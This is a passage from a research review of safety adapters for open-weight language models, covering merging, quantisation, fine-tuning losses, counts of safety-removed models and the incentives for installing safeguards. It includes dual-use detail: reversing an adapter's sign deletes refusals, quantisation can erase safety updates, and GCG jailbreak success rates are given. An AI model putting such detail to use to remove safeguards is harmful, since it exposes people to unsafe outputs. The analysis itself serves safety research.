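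They also searched Hugging Face for adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and sampled 40 results for each. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 listed a different base model from the one searched for, and 11 changed the weights too little to pass a minimum-size check. Many of the mismatched adapters presumably work well on the model they list. But 26 of the 27 Mistral adapters that loaded listed another base, mostly version 0.1 or 0.2, which suggests that developers often don't rebuild their adapters for a new version. If the same is true of safety adapters, someone who moves to a new version will have no matching file, or will load the old one without knowing whether it works.

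### Stacking a safety adapter with task adapters

SafeGene worked well on top of a single task update, but combining more adapters is harder. In *LoRI*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) trained separate LoRAs for refusals, language understanding, maths and programming on each of two models, then merged all four in several ways. In the table, "refusals" is the share of harmful requests refused, and "code" is the share of programming problems solved in at least one of ten attempts.

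| | Llama-3-8B: refusals | Maths | Code | Mistral-7B: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each LoRA used alone | 91.6% | 64.4% | 50.8% | 91.9% |
| Weighted sum of the updates | 84.4% | 57.8% | 22.3% | 75.6% |
| Linear merging | 79.4% | 54.1% | 23.3% | 76.6% |
| Magnitude pruning | 74.4% | 50.3% | 42.4% | 80.9% |
| TIES | 77.8% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 81.9% |
| DARE | 74.1% | 48.9% | 53.5% | 83.4% |

The weighted sum adds the finished updates. Linear merging adds the thin matrices first and multiplies them afterwards, which has a side effect. For two adapters,

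(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

and the last two terms belong to neither adapter. The other three methods thin out the matrices before combining them. Magnitude pruning drops the smallest entries, TIES also removes entries whose signs conflict, and DARE drops entries at random and enlarges the rest.

Every merging method preserved most refusals, but failures to refuse became more common. On Llama, the safety LoRA alone left 8.4% of harmful requests unrefused, while the merged models left between 15.6% and 25.9%. DARE had the highest programming score on Llama but kept the fewest refusals. On Mistral, it kept the most, so a method that preserves refusals in one model may not do so in another.

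Conflicts between adapters may not explain all of these losses. Zhang and colleagues gave every adapter a weight of 0.4, so the weighted sum included the safety update at 40% of its original strength. Testing the safety LoRA alone at that strength would show how much of the loss comes from weakening it.

Their own method, LoRI, is designed to prevent conflicts by fixing each adapter's A matrix at random values, which makes the adapters' updates nearly perpendicular to each other. On Llama, LoRI's refusal rate fell from 92.8% to 86.6% after merging, only slightly better than the best result with ordinary LoRA. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) likewise reports that making updates strictly perpendicular does not by itself keep their meanings separate. These results weaken the case for expecting safety adapters to combine cleanly just because their updates, as Mou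 and colleagues found, are nearly perpendicular to the model's main directions.

Merging can also bring back unwanted behaviour. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that merged adapters caused models to produce reasoning traces again, and attributes this to conflicts in the final layers. Something similar could happen to refusals, but the experiments were not about safety. More encouragingly, *LoRA on the Go* (2025) chooses and weights adapters separately for each input, and reports that destructive interference is not a dominant effect. This requires software that keeps the adapters separate, so a user can't save the result as one fixed set of weights.

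Reducing the strength of each adapter is a simpler remedy. Aharon and colleagues found that merging four suitable adapters at full strength lowered Llama-3.1's maths accuracy from 70.7% to 60.3%, while merging them at half strength left it at 70.5%. However, reducing a safety adapter's strength may also reduce refusals.

Adding a safety update at full strength isn't always best either. *LLM Safety Alignment*, an unreviewed Hugging Face project by LickyArc, compared several repairs for a small Qwen model fine-tuned on medical questions. Fine-tuning had raised the model's unsafe score from 0.047 to 0.213. Adding a safety update at full strength raised the score further, to 0.364, but adding it at half strength lowered the score from 0.213 to 0.186. That was the best result of any repair, though still about four times the original score. The evidence is weak because it comes from one run with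 one judge, and LickyArc chose the strength and reported the result on the same prompts.

### Merging into the full weights

Merging a single LoRA into the model should have the same effect as loading it separately, apart from small rounding differences. This holds only for modules that are fixed additions to the weights. A user can't merge HyperSafe's side network into the weights this way, and merging Lyu and colleagues' concept eraser would stop it from adjusting its strength to the prompt.

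A larger problem arises when somebody averages the merged model with another one. Let S be the safety update and T the update of a second fine-tune of the same original. Then

½(W + S) + ½(W + T) = W + ½S + ½T

so the new model contains the safety update at half strength. If the next person averages that model with one that has no safety update, a quarter remains. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that refusals hold up fairly well at 40%, but several rounds of averaging would leave much less than that. The people doing the averaging may not know that a safety module was there to preserve.

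### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of sixteen values. It is about a quarter the size of the usual 16-bit version, so it is a common choice for laptops and phones.

Rounding can change how often a model refuses, even when it has no added module. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 compressed copies of six models with up to about seven billion parameters. In nine copies, refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a standard measure of text quality stayed roughly level or improved. Seven of the nine were among the eleven copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. The worst was a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format used for running models locally, never moved the judged refusal rate by more than 2.73 points.

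Compression can also make a model more cautious. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so its caution had increased in general. In Kadadekar's tests, which used different prompts, AWQ and GPTQ copies of the same model refused harmful requests less often than the original, by over 20 percentage points. Like Kadadekar, Kaya found that Q4_K_M caused no clear shift, having tested it on two models.

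Kaya replaced the rounding errors with shuffled and random ones to test whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. Individual copies moved by several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors, which cannot be inferred from the number of bits or a general quality score.

Both studies used fairly small models, and the effect may be milder in larger ones. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), the share of safe answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 83.3% to 80.6% under AWQ and 78.7% under GPTQ. Gemma-7B-Instruct became very slightly safer under both methods.

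The order of repair and quantisation matters for a safety module. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le (2026) tested a repair made after quantisation. Le trained a LoRA on a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat quantised with GPTQ, using dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples, and then corrected the LoRA.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR: full precision | ASR: GPTQ copy | Rouge-1: GPTQ copy |
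|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 89.42% | 83.65% | 44.39 |
| After Safe LoRA | 0.19% | 0.19% | 44.07 |
| After SPLoRA | 0.38% | 0% | 42.88 |

Safe LoRA and SPLoRA worked as well on the compressed model as on the full one. But both only remove or reshape parts of an update, so the refusals must have come from the compressed model underneath. They might achieve little on a copy that had lost its refusals during compression. Le describes these experiments as initial, and they cover one model and one task.

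No published study seems to have merged a safety LoRA into a model and then quantised the result. The nearest evidence comes from unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular information. According to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), 4-bit quantisation can in effect return a model to its state before unlearning, because a small update disappears unless it pushes the stored weight across a rounding boundary. *QUAIL* (2026) found that unlearning changed the weights by 0.00003 on average, while 4-bit values were 0.268 apart, so practically every weight rounded to the same value as before.

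Ordinary LoRA updates can be just as small. In Aharon and colleagues' study, one programming adapter had a total change of 1.73 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Spread over a billion weights, that is about 1.73 ÷ √1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00005 per weight.

Still, there are two reasons to doubt that a safety LoRA would vanish. First, a step of 0.268 implies a single scale about 4.3 units wide for the whole model, but the format Kaya mainly tested gives each group of 64 weights its own scale, which usually allows much finer steps. Second, small updates can survive on average. Suppose the steps are 0.01 apart and the update adds 0.001 to every weight. If the weights are spread evenly between steps, about one in ten crosses a boundary and moves by a full 0.01, so the average change is still 0.001. The update becomes larger changes to fewer weights, and only a behavioural test can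 show whether the model still refuses.

The person quantising a model could also repair its safety. *Q-realign* (2026) restores safety during quantisation and takes under 40 minutes for a 7B model on one consumer graphics card. *Q-resafe* (2025) patches an already quantised model, changing only the weights most important to safety.

### Further fine-tuning

Training a safety adapter further can erase what it learned. Zhang and colleagues trained a LoRA on safety examples, then on a task. They report "severe catastrophic forgetting" of refusals, especially after about 170,000 language-understanding examples, but give the results only as a graph. Forgetting was mildest with a version of LoRI that lets each task change only a tenth of the entries in B. The entries chosen for different tasks hardly overlap, so later training leaves most of the safety entries unchanged. This works only if whoever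 does the later training also uses LoRI.

Anyone who has kept the safety adapter as a separate file can avoid the problem by fine-tuning without it and adding it afterwards. In Kim and colleagues' image experiments, safety LoRAs blocked more nudity when added after fine-tuning than when present during it. Wang and colleagues propose using SafeGene in the same way to repair models that developers update repeatedly, but they tested it only on models that had been fine-tuned once.

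### What detachable and merged modules protect against

A module is detachable if the model runs without it, as with a safety LoRA kept as a separate file. Such a LoRA is easy to replace, adjust in strength or reapply after an update, but it is also easy to lose. Someone who copies the model to another computer may leave the file behind, and the model will work normally except that it refuses less.

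Once a safety module is merged into a model's weights, everyone who downloads the model gets it, even if they don't know it exists. Merging therefore suits an uploader who wants to share a repaired model with people who won't read the instructions. But later averaging, quantisation or training can weaken the module, and replacing it with a better one is harder because the new owner may not have the original file or know what the uploader added.

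Both forms address accidental loss of safety. The separate file helps people who know that fine-tuning may have damaged a model and want to repair it. Merging also protects people who would never have looked for a repair. Neither form stops someone who wants to remove the refusals, because they can choose not to load a separate file, and they still control the weights after merging. Kaya notes that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safety training directly.

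A safety module can still be useful after someone deliberately removes a model's refusals, if the model then passes to someone else. A downloader might want the writing style or specialist knowledge of an adapter published without refusals, and be glad to have the refusals back. But NeWTral's results on public adapters were modest, so that downloader would do better to start from a different adapter if a suitable one exists.

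## How widely safeguards, capability adapters and safety-removed models are used

The best way to compare the spread of safeguards and capabilities would be to count the people who run safety adapters and those who run adapters for a skill or style, but nobody seems to have published such numbers. Researchers instead count downloads, repositories (hub pages that each hold a model or adapter), applications that use a model, and occasionally a model's individual runs on a hosted service. Download counts are the most common measure, and they are easy to mistake for the number of users.

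### Why downloads are not users

Hugging Face counts any web request to a model's stored files as a download, which makes downloads "a very noisy metric", according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Many of these requests are automated. A hobbyist who fetched a model once and used it every evening would add one download, while a company that started fifty servers every morning, each fetching the same model, would add 1,500 in thirty days.

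Some download requests don't lead to use. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of vLLM, a program for serving language models, whose automated tests fetch a small model called OPT-125M that hardly anyone uses for anything else. To reduce such noise, they worked from Hugging Face's internal logs, counted at most one download per user per day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For some analyses, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models automatically.

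Download totals depend heavily on how downloads are counted. Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads across the whole Hugging Face hub between June 2020 and August 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba's models alone had more than 3 billion in six months of 2026. Open models became more popular in between, but much of the gap probably comes from counting repeated requests. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a review Hugging Face published in August, includes a more extreme case. People and programs fetched all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into vectors for search, 1.55 billion times in seven months, yet only 5,156 accounts had liked it. According to the same summary, AI coding agents are also becoming a source of traffic on the hub.

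Downloads can understate use too. Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that they measure how often files are retrieved, not how often anyone runs the model afterwards. Someone who uses a model through a website or gets it from another registry adds nothing to its Hugging Face total.

Another common measure is the number of derivatives, which are models that other people have built on a given model. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses it alongside downloads. Because a derivative may have no users, Interconnects counts only those with more than five downloads. The total also depends on which models qualify as derivatives. For Alibaba's Qwen family, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 derivatives in March, or over 200,000 including every model tagged "Qwen". Constellation Research quotes a figure of 151,448 from Hugging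 Face's August review, and Alibaba told Fortune that there were more than 300,000.

Hugging Face's two narrower figures are roughly consistent. The August review reports 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. At that rate, the total would have grown from 113,000 in mid-March to about 140,000 to 145,000 by mid-August. Alibaba presumably used a broader definition.

### The share of downloads going to adapters

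Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to record how the most popular models had been made. The sample contained the 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week of the study. Together, these models received 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face's March review gives the same percentage for only 200 models, apparently by mistake.) The table shows the share of downloads that went to models made with each method.

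| Method | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (LoRA and similar) | 0.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Quantisation | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Merging | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Models made with LoRA and similar methods received just under a tenth of downloads in 2025, and compressed copies received more. The first row groups models by training method, so it may include models whose makers merged the adapter into the weights before uploading. The rows can overlap because a model could have several labels.

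These methods are only some of the ways to derive one model from another. Over the whole period, 21% of downloads went to models made by supervised fine-tuning of an existing model, 16% to models made by further pre-training and 4% to quantised copies. Longpre and colleagues report that 7% of downloads went to models derived at least twice, but the paper's separate shares for second-round methods add up to 16%, so the true figure is unclear. A reliable figure would be a useful measure of how often a safety module has to keep working after a second round of changes.

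The categories don't distinguish adapters by purpose, so the 8.8% combines adapters for styles, skills and languages with any safety adapters popular enough to have made a weekly top 200. Among downloads since 2020 of models less than a year old, 2.8% went to sd-concepts-library, compared with 3.6% for OpenAI. The library is a community collection of textual inversions, small files that add a character or style to the image generator Stable Diffusion. Such files can therefore rival a large company's models in downloads.

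Such success is rare. Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese news site, reports from Hugging Face's August review that the hub held 2.96 million models, 85.6% of which had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. The March review had put that share at about half, so the two reviews probably counted differently. In the August review, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. A safety adapter with 150 downloads would be doing about as well as most models on the hub, even though it would have far fewer downloads than a famous style LoRA.

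A fair comparison would match each safety adapter with capability adapters for the same base model, released at about the same time. Release timing matters because interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's March review.

### Adapters in use, and adapters that don't work

Requests to a service measure actual use more directly than downloads do. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) analyses which LoRAs people load when they generate images on commercial services. The most popular 5% of adapters accounted for 53.5% of uses. Popularity also changed quickly, with a turnover rate of 54.5% over twelve hours.

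About 90% of these adapters appeared with no more than two base models, and only five appeared with 18 or more. Because a safety LoRA is tied to one original model, its maker would have to publish many versions to protect users of a service that offers many base models.

The number of adapters that a search returns for a model greatly overstates how many a user of that model could load. In the random sample of 80 adapters described earlier, Aharon and colleagues found only six (7.5%) that passed their checks for the base model they had searched for. When they repeated the audit with models of other sizes, the pass rate ranged from 0% to 15%. These results don't measure how often adapters fail in general, because many of the rejected ones were made for another base model.

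### Safety-removed models

The most detailed count of models with deliberately removed refusals comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using keywords in several languages and the upload lists of known makers of such models, and found 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted these into categories and rejected about 30% as false matches.

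| Repositories on Hugging Face | Count |
|---|---|
| Original safety-removed models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safety training | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

The hub had 2.43 million model repositories at the start of 2026, so these make up about half a percent of the total. Makers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before November 2025, and about 338 a month in the next four and a half months.

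Each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the copies were spread very unevenly. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. Without that maker, the average falls to about 1.9. Three accounts uploaded 52% of the copies. At least 1,055 accounts had published originals, and 61% of those accounts had published only one.

10a Labs argues that copying makes safety-removed models hard to eliminate, because a copy stays available when the original disappears. That is plausible, but the figures do not measure how many models survive only as copies. The copies can disappear too. One of the three large accounts, which had published 936 of them, is no longer on Hugging Face, and neither are its models.

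This sort of copying is not limited to safety-removed models. According to The AI Wire's summary, there were 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers, and Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54 of them. Two of the three large accounts in the 10a Labs study belong to a team that converts models in bulk. One of those two accounts takes requests from the public, and the other had more than 26,000 uploads, of which safety-removed models were a small part. The same people could just as easily convert a model with a safety LoRA merged into its weights if somebody asked.

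GPT-5 classified the candidates in a single pass, and 10a Labs did not have people check a sample, so nobody knows how many repositories it misclassified. The keyword search would have missed models whose pages don't advertise the removal, and it did not cover other hubs such as ModelScope. But the total is probably the right order of magnitude, because two earlier studies that 10a Labs cites found 8,608 and about 11,000 uncensored models by other methods.

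Some models labeled uncensored also still refuse many unsafe requests. In the first of those earlier studies, such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average. Most importantly, 10a Labs counted repositories rather than downloads, so its count reflects how many people made and copied safety-removed models, but not how many people use them.

### Applications that use safety-removed models

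To measure use more directly, 10a Labs also searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and identified 1,643 applications that used such a model, made it the default, or recommended it. The classifier labelled 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous in purpose. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group overall, at 37%.

Most of these applications seem to have a small audience. They had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) in total, an average of seven each. More than a third of the stars belonged to a cluster of 109 applications built on one maker's models, and the others averaged about five. Stars are a poor measure of use, but a widely used public project would normally have many more. An application with few stars could still serve many people if its owner runs it as a private service or a chat bot.

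Developers created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, several months before the surge in new safety-removed models. 10a Labs attributes the acceleration to Ollama, a program that lets users download a model from its own registry and run it with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, while those for 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of models available in Ollama's registry accounted for 30% of the applications.

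On this account, ease of installation matters more than the number of models available. The evidence is suggestive at best, because 10a Labs did not compare the trend with applications built on ordinary open models. Those applications may have multiplied just as fast in the same months, because AI coding tools made it easier to write any application. The figures for Ollama do confirm that even if someone added up the Hugging Face downloads, the total would miss much of these models' use.

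### The unknown number of safety LoRAs

No comparable count seems to exist for safety LoRAs, or for models corrected with Safe LoRA or a similar procedure. Longpre and colleagues had no category for them, and 10a Labs looked only for models whose safeguards had been removed, so the number in circulation is unknown.

Models with restored safeguards would be harder to count than safety-removed models. People who remove a model's refusals usually say so in its name to attract downloads, so a keyword search can find these models. But someone who restores refusals to a medical model may describe it only as a medical model, and neither Safe LoRA nor a merged safety LoRA leaves a visible trace in the published file.

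Obvious search terms would also return irrelevant results. "Safe" matches safetensors, the standard file format for weights on Hugging Face, and "safety" matches filters, test datasets and models made for research on attacks. A researcher would have to read each page, identify the file's base model and, ideally, run a safety test before and after loading the file. Published results should include the search terms and date, because a search with the wrong terms may find nothing even if relevant files exist.

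The popularity of fine-tuning software doesn't show how many people correct their fine-tunes for safety, because a correction such as Safe LoRA is a separate step. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) lists many packages with LoRA built in, including Hugging Face's PEFT, the fine-tuning tool Unsloth and the serving programs vLLM and SGLang. With PEFT, setting up LoRA takes only two extra commands. A safety LoRA in the standard format benefits from all this support, so a shortage of compatible software is unlikely to limit its use.

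A similar GitHub search for applications that load a safety adapter would be more informative. Finding even a few dozen would be the first real evidence that people use safety adapters outside the laboratory.

### How much people use filters

Some download figures are available for filters, and they can be very large. Falcons AI, a company in the United Arab Emirates, publishes a classifier that sorts images into "normal" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). According to Middle East AI News' *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads* (2025), the classifier was downloaded 50.8 million times from Hugging Face in the 28 days to 14 February 2025. All of DeepSeek's models together were downloaded 3.7 million times in the same period, just after the Chinese company had become world news. The article ranks the classifier sixth on Hugging Face, but it gives the number of models there as 1,400, which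 is far too low.

By June 2026 the count had dropped by almost 90%. A copy of the model's own page from 14 June, Falcons AI's *Fine-Tuned Vision Transformer (ViT) for NSFW Image Classification*, gives 6,164,908 downloads for the previous month. Even at that level, the classifier gained 200 downloads, more than most models on the hub ever get, about every minute and a half. (Listings of the model also show the figure 85.8M, which is its number of parameters. A further-trained version by perrytheplatypus, in *falconsai-finetuned-nsfw-detect*, has the same size and had 1,064 downloads in a month.)

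Neither page gives a reason for the drop in downloads, but the classifier probably did not lose nine in ten of its users. A few large automated systems could have produced most of the 2025 downloads, then stopped fetching the file at every startup or switched to something else.

Replicate, a company that runs models for customers over the internet, also hosts the classifier and counts runs instead of downloads. Falcons AI's Replicate page listed 133.6 million runs in a copy from 24 July 2026 and 154.8 million in a copy from 6 September, an increase of 21.2 million in 44 days, or about 480,000 a day. Each run is a use of the filter, so runs are much better evidence than downloads that the classifier is in regular use. They still don't show how many users it has, because one busy website could account for most of the runs.

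These figures also don't measure how many people apply the filter to AI-generated images. Falcons AI recommends it for explicit or inappropriate content in general, and Middle East AI News links its popularity to the moderation of pictures that users upload to websites, which include both AI-generated images and photographs. The classifier's success is evidence that website operators and other deployers will install a safeguard that solves a problem they already have, but it is only indirect evidence about safeguards for fine-tuned models.

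It doesn't indicate how widely people use text filters such as Llama Guard and Granite Guardian, which are closer substitutes for a safety LoRA on a language model. Downloads would be a particularly poor measure of that use, because a company can download a filter once and use it to check every message its customers send.

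## The argument that optional safeguards will spread less

Nobody has counted the safety LoRAs in circulation, so predictions about their spread have to start from the incentives of the people who would install them. An optional safeguard is one that the user must add. The case for expecting few people to add one has four premises:

1. People install modules that benefit them.
2. The benefit of a refusal falls largely on other people.
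3. A safety module costs its user something: setup time, calibration data, unwanted refusals or lost accuracy.
4. Copying and repackaging carry forward what downstream users request.

Therefore, people will adopt an optional safeguard less than an adapter for a skill, a style or a kind of content.

Premise 2 does most of the work. Capability adapters also cost their users time and sometimes accuracy, so premise 3 separates the two kinds of module only if the safety module gives its user less in return. In the simplest terms, someone installs a module when

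private benefit > private cost

If people personally gain almost nothing from installing a safety module, ten minutes of setup is enough to put them off. Making the module free and harmless would remove their objections, but it wouldn't give them a reason to install it.

### Do people install what benefits them?

People also use modules they didn't choose. The image generator DiffuseCraft gives users negative embeddings for quality even if they have never heard of them, and an employee may add a safeguard because company policy requires it. Some people would add one to benefit others, just as many already give away models they spent weeks training.

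People can also misjudge what would benefit them, like the developer who never checks whether a fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests. Premise 1 is therefore best read as a claim about people who choose their own modules based on what they expect to gain.

No published survey seems to have asked fine-tuners whether they expect to benefit from a safety module. The closest evidence is what they write about their models. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 derivatives of four small language models from Hugging Face, kept the 1,298 whose pages contained keywords about fine-tuning or safety, and used a language model to check what each page documented.

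| Documented on the model's page | Pages, out of 1,298 |
|---|---|
| The task | 1,067 (82%) |
| The training method | 1,060 (82%) |
| The dataset | 362 (28%) |
| Anything about safety | 147 (11%) |

Safety was mentioned for 14% of the derivatives of the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Even these figures overstate the interest in safeguards, because the check counted safety-related intentions of any kind. For example, Han and Takahashi recorded a safety note for one model they went on to test whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals.

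If a model's page doesn't mention safety, that is not strong evidence that the fine-tuner didn't care about it. Most pages also leave out the dataset, which every fine-tuner must have cared about. Some fine-tuners probably assume that the original model's safety training survived and see nothing to report. But the census suggests that few fine-tuners expect a mention of safety to attract users.

### Who gains from a refusal

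When a model refuses to help write a threatening letter, the refusal benefits the person who would have received it and leaves the user who asked for it worse off, at least in the user's own view. Economists call a benefit to outsiders a positive externality, and expect people to provide too little of anything that mostly benefits others.

Businesses are the main exception, because an unsafe reply can lose them customers or bring a fine. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this with one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. One example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee for access, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for customers.

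In the model, accidents become rarer as the amount of safety training data grows. Each firm has a target for the total amount, and its own contribution is whatever the provider's training leaves to be done:

target = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

firm's own contribution = max(0, target − provider's contribution)

Here b is the scale of the accident costs that fall on the firm, A is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of a safety example, and β is how quickly accidents decline with more data.

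If β = 1, the target is the square root of bA/λ. When bA/λ is 100, the firm wants 10 units of safety training, so if the provider's work is worth 6 units, the firm adds 4. If the firm's loss from accidents were only a quarter as large, its target would fall to 5 and it would add nothing. Someone who runs a model privately and suffers no loss from unsafe replies has b = 0, so their target is zero.

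So the same formula supports premise 2 for a private user but contradicts it for a public-facing business. Tsoy also finds that competition generally leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals.

The provider has a weaker incentive. Its safety training helps every firm, but after bargaining over fees it keeps only part of the gain, so it may invest too little. Firms might collectively be willing to pay for more, but they negotiate separately and have no way to do so. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem, and the publisher of a free safety adapter would face a more severe one. Under Tsoy's formulas, a provider with no bargaining power earns nothing above its running costs and makes no additional investment in safety. Applying this to free adapters goes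 beyond Tsoy's analysis, which leaves open-weight models to later work. But it is consistent with the fact that most published safety adapters come from researchers, who are rewarded with publications rather than fees.

*Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), an earlier model of how firms adapt general-purpose technology, likewise finds that a firm may free-ride on the original developer's work when investing more itself wouldn't be profitable. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) extends this model by separating investment in safety from investment in performance, since the most profitable product may not be the safest.

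These are theoretical results, and Tsoy's depend on particular assumptions about costs and competition. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lesser harms, such as toxic replies and bad advice. The exclusion matters because a firm has the least reason to prevent harms that are too large for it to pay for or too hard to trace to it.

Chhabra and colleagues tested a simplified version of SPECTRA, the method that writes a refusal direction into a fine-tune's weights, on a medical fine-tune of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Before the repair, the model already refused all 100 plainly worded harmful requests. But GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text that will make the model comply, succeeded 31% of the time. After the repair, it succeeded 4% of the time. A doctor who used this model alone at home would notice no improvement, but a company that offered it to the public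 would be better protected against hostile users.

A company whose customers want fewer refusals has a business reason to remove them, the opposite of the incentive for Tsoy's travel agencies. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, paid the creator of the Dolphin models for a version of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed. Other people published 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face, and 77 projects on GitHub use either the model or Venice's service.

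Some people want protection for themselves or their families. A parent might want a home chatbot to refuse a child's questions about drugs, and a person recovering from an eating disorder might want it to refuse requests for extreme diets. In both cases the person who installs the safeguard benefits from the refusal, although the person typing the request may not welcome it at the time. Many of them would probably choose an application with protections built in, because loading a LoRA means running their own model.

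### What a safety module costs its user

The loss of accuracy can be close to zero, as SafeGene's results suggested. Unwanted refusals are a bigger concern. The best recent evidence on them comes from Han and Takahashi, who compared their Safety Direction Adapter with two earlier repairs on the same public fine-tunes. SafetyLock pushes a model's internal activations towards safe replies while it runs. RESTA adds a full-size set of weight changes, computed by subtracting a deliberately unaligned copy of a model from the aligned original.

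The table gives the average change in points on 0-to-100 scales. A positive number is always an improvement. The third column shows how often the model answers harmless prompts.

| Fine-tunes and repair | Safety | Harmless prompts answered | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, SafetyLock | +5.8 | −13.8 | −6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RESTA | +5.9 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
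| Qwen3-1.7B, Safety Direction Adapter | +3.5 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Safety Direction Adapter | +1.3 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Safety Direction Adapter | +5.6 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

SafetyLock and RESTA improved safety by almost the same amount, but SafetyLock nearly halved the share of harmless prompts that the models answered, from 30.0% to 16.2%, while RESTA raised it slightly. Safety can therefore improve without more unwanted refusals. But the Safety Direction Adapter caused more unwanted refusals on the two larger models, which are closer in size to the models people use for serious work.

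The test makes the problem look worse than it would be in everyday use, because many of the prompts deliberately resemble harmful requests and Han and Takahashi instructed every model to refuse anything unsafe. The scores are also noisy. Three language models judged each reply, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of the replies they scored.

Chhabra and colleagues report a negligible change in unwanted refusals when they applied SPECTRA to five public fine-tunes. Their method is meant to act mainly on harmful prompts. If h is the output of the layer they modify, the repair adds a push along the refusal direction r with strength

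β = α rᵀΠh

where α is a constant and Π keeps only the directions that are most active on harmful prompts. If a harmless prompt produces little activity in those directions, β is small and the model behaves much as before. The formula doesn't guarantee this, since a nurse's question about a fatal dose may activate many of the same directions as a poisoner's. The evidence for a low cost is therefore the test results, which come from models based on Llama-2 and Gemma 2.

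People also accept considerable performance losses in modules they want. In Han and Takahashi's tests, public fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B scored about 9 points lower on knowledge and reasoning than the models they came from. The four Qwen fine-tunes' answer rate on harmless prompts also fell by 20 points. Their makers published them anyway, presumably because they cared more about the new skill. A two-point drop from a safety module is small by comparison, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for low uptake.

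Checking the adapter may take more work than running it. The same Safety Direction Adapter lowered the average score across all the tests for three of the eight Llama fine-tunes, and Han and Takahashi advise anyone with a sensitive application to test the model with and without the adapter before releasing the model. A hobbyist would have to assemble a test suite for this, which a company may already have.

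There is also a cost to the maker, which the four premises leave out. For each weight matrix W, the Safety Direction Adapter adds

ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

where v is the safety direction, scaled to length 1, and λ is the strength. With λ = −1, the same formula removes everything that W writes along v, which is a standard way to delete a model's refusals. A file that strengthens refusals can therefore weaken them if someone reverses its sign. For this reason, Han and Takahashi plan to release their adapters in stages with a misuse review instead of publishing them without restriction. Someone who makes a style adapter has no such reason to hold back, so caution among the makers could slow the spread of safety modules even if users wanted them.

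### What copying carries forward

Most people who download a compressed model get it from someone other than its developer. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries who quantise, fine-tune and repackage models for everyone else. Premise 4 assumes that these intermediaries pass on what their audience asks for.

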